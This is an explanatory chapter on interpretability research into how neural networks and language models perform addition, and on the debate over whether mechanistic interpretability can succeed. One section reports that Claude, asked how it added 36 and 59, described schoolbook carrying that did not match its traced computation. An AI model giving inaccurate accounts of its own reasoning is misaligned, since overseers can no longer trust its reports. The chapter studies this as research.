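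### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained two networks on addition modulo 59, one a standard transformer and the other with its attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. The Clock has to multiply values from the two numbers, which ordinary attention can do but fixed attention can't. Both networks learned to answer every sum correctly.

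The network with fixed attention seemed to use the midpoint between two points on a circle. On a clock face, 10 + 3 and 12 + 1 both give 1. The midpoints of both pairs lie on the same line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1, so the line identifies the answer. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza because the lines divide the disc into slices.

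The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. If a network uses this method, its answers should therefore be least certain when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. This was true of the network with fixed attention but not of the standard one. When the team left the fixed-attention network with only one of its circles, it answered 32.8% of the sums correctly and failed at particular differences between the two numbers, as predicted. With three circles, each weak on different pairs of numbers, it answered 91.4% correctly.

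The two networks may be more alike than they first seemed. They had looked like another case of one behaviour with two mechanisms, like the Sussex robots C1 and C2. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes one general strategy shared by networks of several designs. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then downloaded the two original networks and examined all the neurons of each frequency as a group. In both networks, these neurons received practically the same input, a disc of midpoints. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm, and that the Clock as first described is possible but doesn't arise naturally in training.

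Zhong and colleagues had also measured a clear difference in the two networks' final scores, so part of the dispute is about how much two computations can differ and still count as the same algorithm. The new analysis does not overturn the findings about circles and frequencies, but the account of how the network combines the two numbers may need correcting. Many other networks remain unexplained. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles.

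### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. A single neuron in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute for the MLP layers, made of 30 million features like those in the chess study. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer. Because the substitute is imperfect, they treated the result as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activity inside the original model.

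For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

| Path | Features for the inputs | Features that combine them | Features for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | a number near 36, a number near 60 | near 36 plus near 60 | sum near 92 |
| Last digit | ends in 6, ends in 9 | 6 plus 9 | sum ends in 5 |

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the answer. The features that combine the inputs work like a memorised addition table.

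The model needs this intermediate step because a feature becomes active when its inputs add up to more than a threshold. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" took its input directly from the separate digits and became active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four inputs, so at least one of them would also exceed the threshold and activate the feature for a wrong sum.

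When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the explanation doesn't predict every detail.

Better evidence comes from texts that don't look like arithmetic. The "6 plus 9" feature, which Lindsey and colleagues had found in a plain sum, was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998, as their explanation implied.

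### What Claude said about its method

The team also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But when the team traced the answer to this version of the question, they found the same kinds of features as before. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from people's written descriptions, and separately learned to add in whatever way made its predictions accurate.

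The tracing captures only part of the computation, so it can't rule out that the model also carries a 1 somewhere. But Claude's description leaves out the rough estimate, an essential part of the method the team traced. Asking a model how it reached an answer is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models learn a general procedure for arithmetic or memorise the answers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. To find which parts of a model matter for arithmetic, they used patching, which copies a part's activity from one run of the model into another. For example, a part matters if copying its activity from a run on 21 + 17 into a run on 226 − 68 makes the answer 38 more likely.

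In the smaller Llama model, most of the MLP layers and a few parts of the attention layers mattered. When the team replaced the activity of everything else with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance. As with Shapley values, we can't tell from this result what those parts do.

Nikankin and colleagues then looked at the most important neurons, about 200 in each of the later layers. Many respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers, or to a first number within a certain range. Many small contributions add up to give 158 the highest score, so no single neuron has to identify it. They call this a "bag of heuristics", and they assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of pattern.

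To test this, they disabled all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted that type's pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other sums. When they disabled neurons from several patterns that fitted a particular sum, accuracy fell much more than when they disabled the same number of other neurons.

The account explains mistakes less well. The sums the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than those it got right, which counts against the hypothesis that it fails when too few heuristics apply. In the wrong sums, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, but the difference is too small to explain why the model fails on one sum and not on another.

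### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. In all three, a number's representation resembles a helix. One part increases steadily with the number, while other parts go round circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating these circles, as in the Clock:

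| Circle repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested the helix representation by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activity with a helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score 86% as much as patching in the right number's actual activity did. A polynomial of the same size reached only 37%, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no real effect.

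Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention copies the two helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into scores. 1% of the neurons are enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the test prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with formulas based on the helices, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

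But they couldn't find out exactly how layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. They suspect that these layers use the same trigonometric rules as the small network. This step would make the method a Clock, but researchers now dispute it in the small networks. The evidence for the helix is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the rotation.

### Do these accounts conflict?

The three accounts partly describe the same things in different terms. For example, Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron a heuristic if it is active whenever the first number is even, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it follows the circle that repeats every 2. In all three accounts, the model combines information about the sum's rough size and about remainders, such as its last digit.

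The two accounts disagree about whether the model has a single procedure. A Clock treats all numbers alike, whereas a bag of heuristics may work well for some sums and badly for others. GPT-J gets about a fifth of the sums wrong, which would fit either account, since a Clock with noisy circles would also make mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods in the same model, and their evidence for it was weaker in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models. Each account may well be right about part of the calculation.

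*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) suggests that a model stores a carry as a continuous quantity, which it rounds with some noise, rather than as a definite yes or no. If so, mistakes should be most common where this quantity is close to a rounding boundary.

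A small transformer can also learn to carry properly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (October 2026) describes one trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model formed an explicit representation of the carry at these spaces. According to the paper, this doesn't contradict the findings about heuristics, because the training data of large language models never required them to carry systematically.

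### The objection from complexity

Three research groups have produced three incomplete accounts of how language models do a simple sum. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think people should have expected no better. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article on the website AI Frontiers, they criticise mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network from its neurons and circuits up.

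Hendrycks and Hiscott argue mainly that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts influence one another weakly and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People can't fully explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space and not the one next to it. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that it is only an assumption that AI models reason by processes people can grasp.

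Like Yampolskiy, they also argue that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to capture. Its weights fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture the model, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary also leaves out the rare cases that follow no simple rule, and these are often the dangerous ones.

Finally, they point to the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on different text. A DeepMind team spent months finding the neurons behind one skill in a 70-billion-parameter model, but those neurons did worse when the format of the question changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns on this work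 as "roughly nonexistent".

This objection combines three claims: that no short explanation exists, that people couldn't find one in time for it to be useful, and that an explanation wouldn't help them anticipate new behaviour. The evidence from arithmetic is different for each.

### Does a short explanation exist?

A few lines of trigonometry account for nearly all of the scores of the network that adds modulo 113, and the network performed even better without the part they don't account for. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that a model with a short explanation must be larger than necessary, and in this case they are right.

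A language model could need terabytes because it has an enormous number of skills, even if each has a fairly short explanation. GPT-J needs only a small share of its neurons for addition, and the others may be doing something else.

Analysts may also miss a short explanation because they describe the network in the wrong terms. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use every possible frequency, and researchers concluded that their method was less interpretable than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the analysis had used frequencies suited to addition, and that the network needs only a few of the frequencies suited to multiplication.

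The network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3¹ to 3⁶ are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. So 2 × 6 is 3² × 3³, and adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 12 is 5 modulo 7. The network adds the exponents by rotation.

The point about rare cases is much stronger. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas lose about a quarter of the performance, and the heuristics explain little about which sums go wrong. An engineer who wanted to know where GPT-J's addition fails would still have to test it. The existing explanations cover the typical case best, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect.

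### Can people find it in time?

Analysis has been slow so far. Nanda and colleagues needed much manual effort to analyze one tiny network, and other researchers were still revising the account nearly three years later. Anthropic was reasonably quick with Claude 3.5 Haiku, publishing its analysis five months after releasing the model in October 2024. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and say that even then they capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that the developers of language models don't understand how the models do most of what they do.

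Analysis could become faster in two ways. A feature identified in one place can help explain others, as the "6 plus 9" feature did for the journal citation. AI systems can also do some of the work, since a group of AI agents recovered most of the known findings about the Sokoban network. Neither shows that analysis could keep up with new models, so the evidence at present best supports the claim that it would fall behind.

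Some researchers have turned to more modest aims. In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which also break a network's activity into features. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks has worked on. Researchers using it look for patterns across many neurons and change them, for example to make a model more honest, without tracing the circuits behind them.

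Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued the opposite a month before their article, in an essay calling for more work on mechanistic interpretability. He wrote that the law requires an explanation for some decisions, and that recent papers had shown interpretability can help people understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins.

The two approaches are closer in practice than they appear in this debate. The helix is a pattern across many neurons, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found it before they looked at any single neuron. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues likewise made progress by studying groups of neurons. The comparison with the weather is also a better argument for explaining in larger units than for giving up on explanation. Meteorologists can explain yesterday's storm in terms of pressure and moisture, even though chaos limits their forecasts.

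### Does it help anyone foresee new behaviour?

A summary can help predict what an existing network will do. Zhong and colleagues could predict which sums their network would find hard with one circle, and Anthropic's team could make Claude predict a particular wrong year. But Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a summary may fail in the unusual cases where foresight matters most. No account of addition in language models is yet good enough to predict which sums a model will get wrong.

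Predicting what a network will learn is even harder. Even with a nearly complete explanation of one trained network, Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when another would suddenly improve. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that larger or smaller language models may learn different ways to add, and that models which split numbers into single digits must learn a different method. An explanation of addition in GPT-J is therefore only a hypothesis about how another model adds, and researchers would have to test it on that model.
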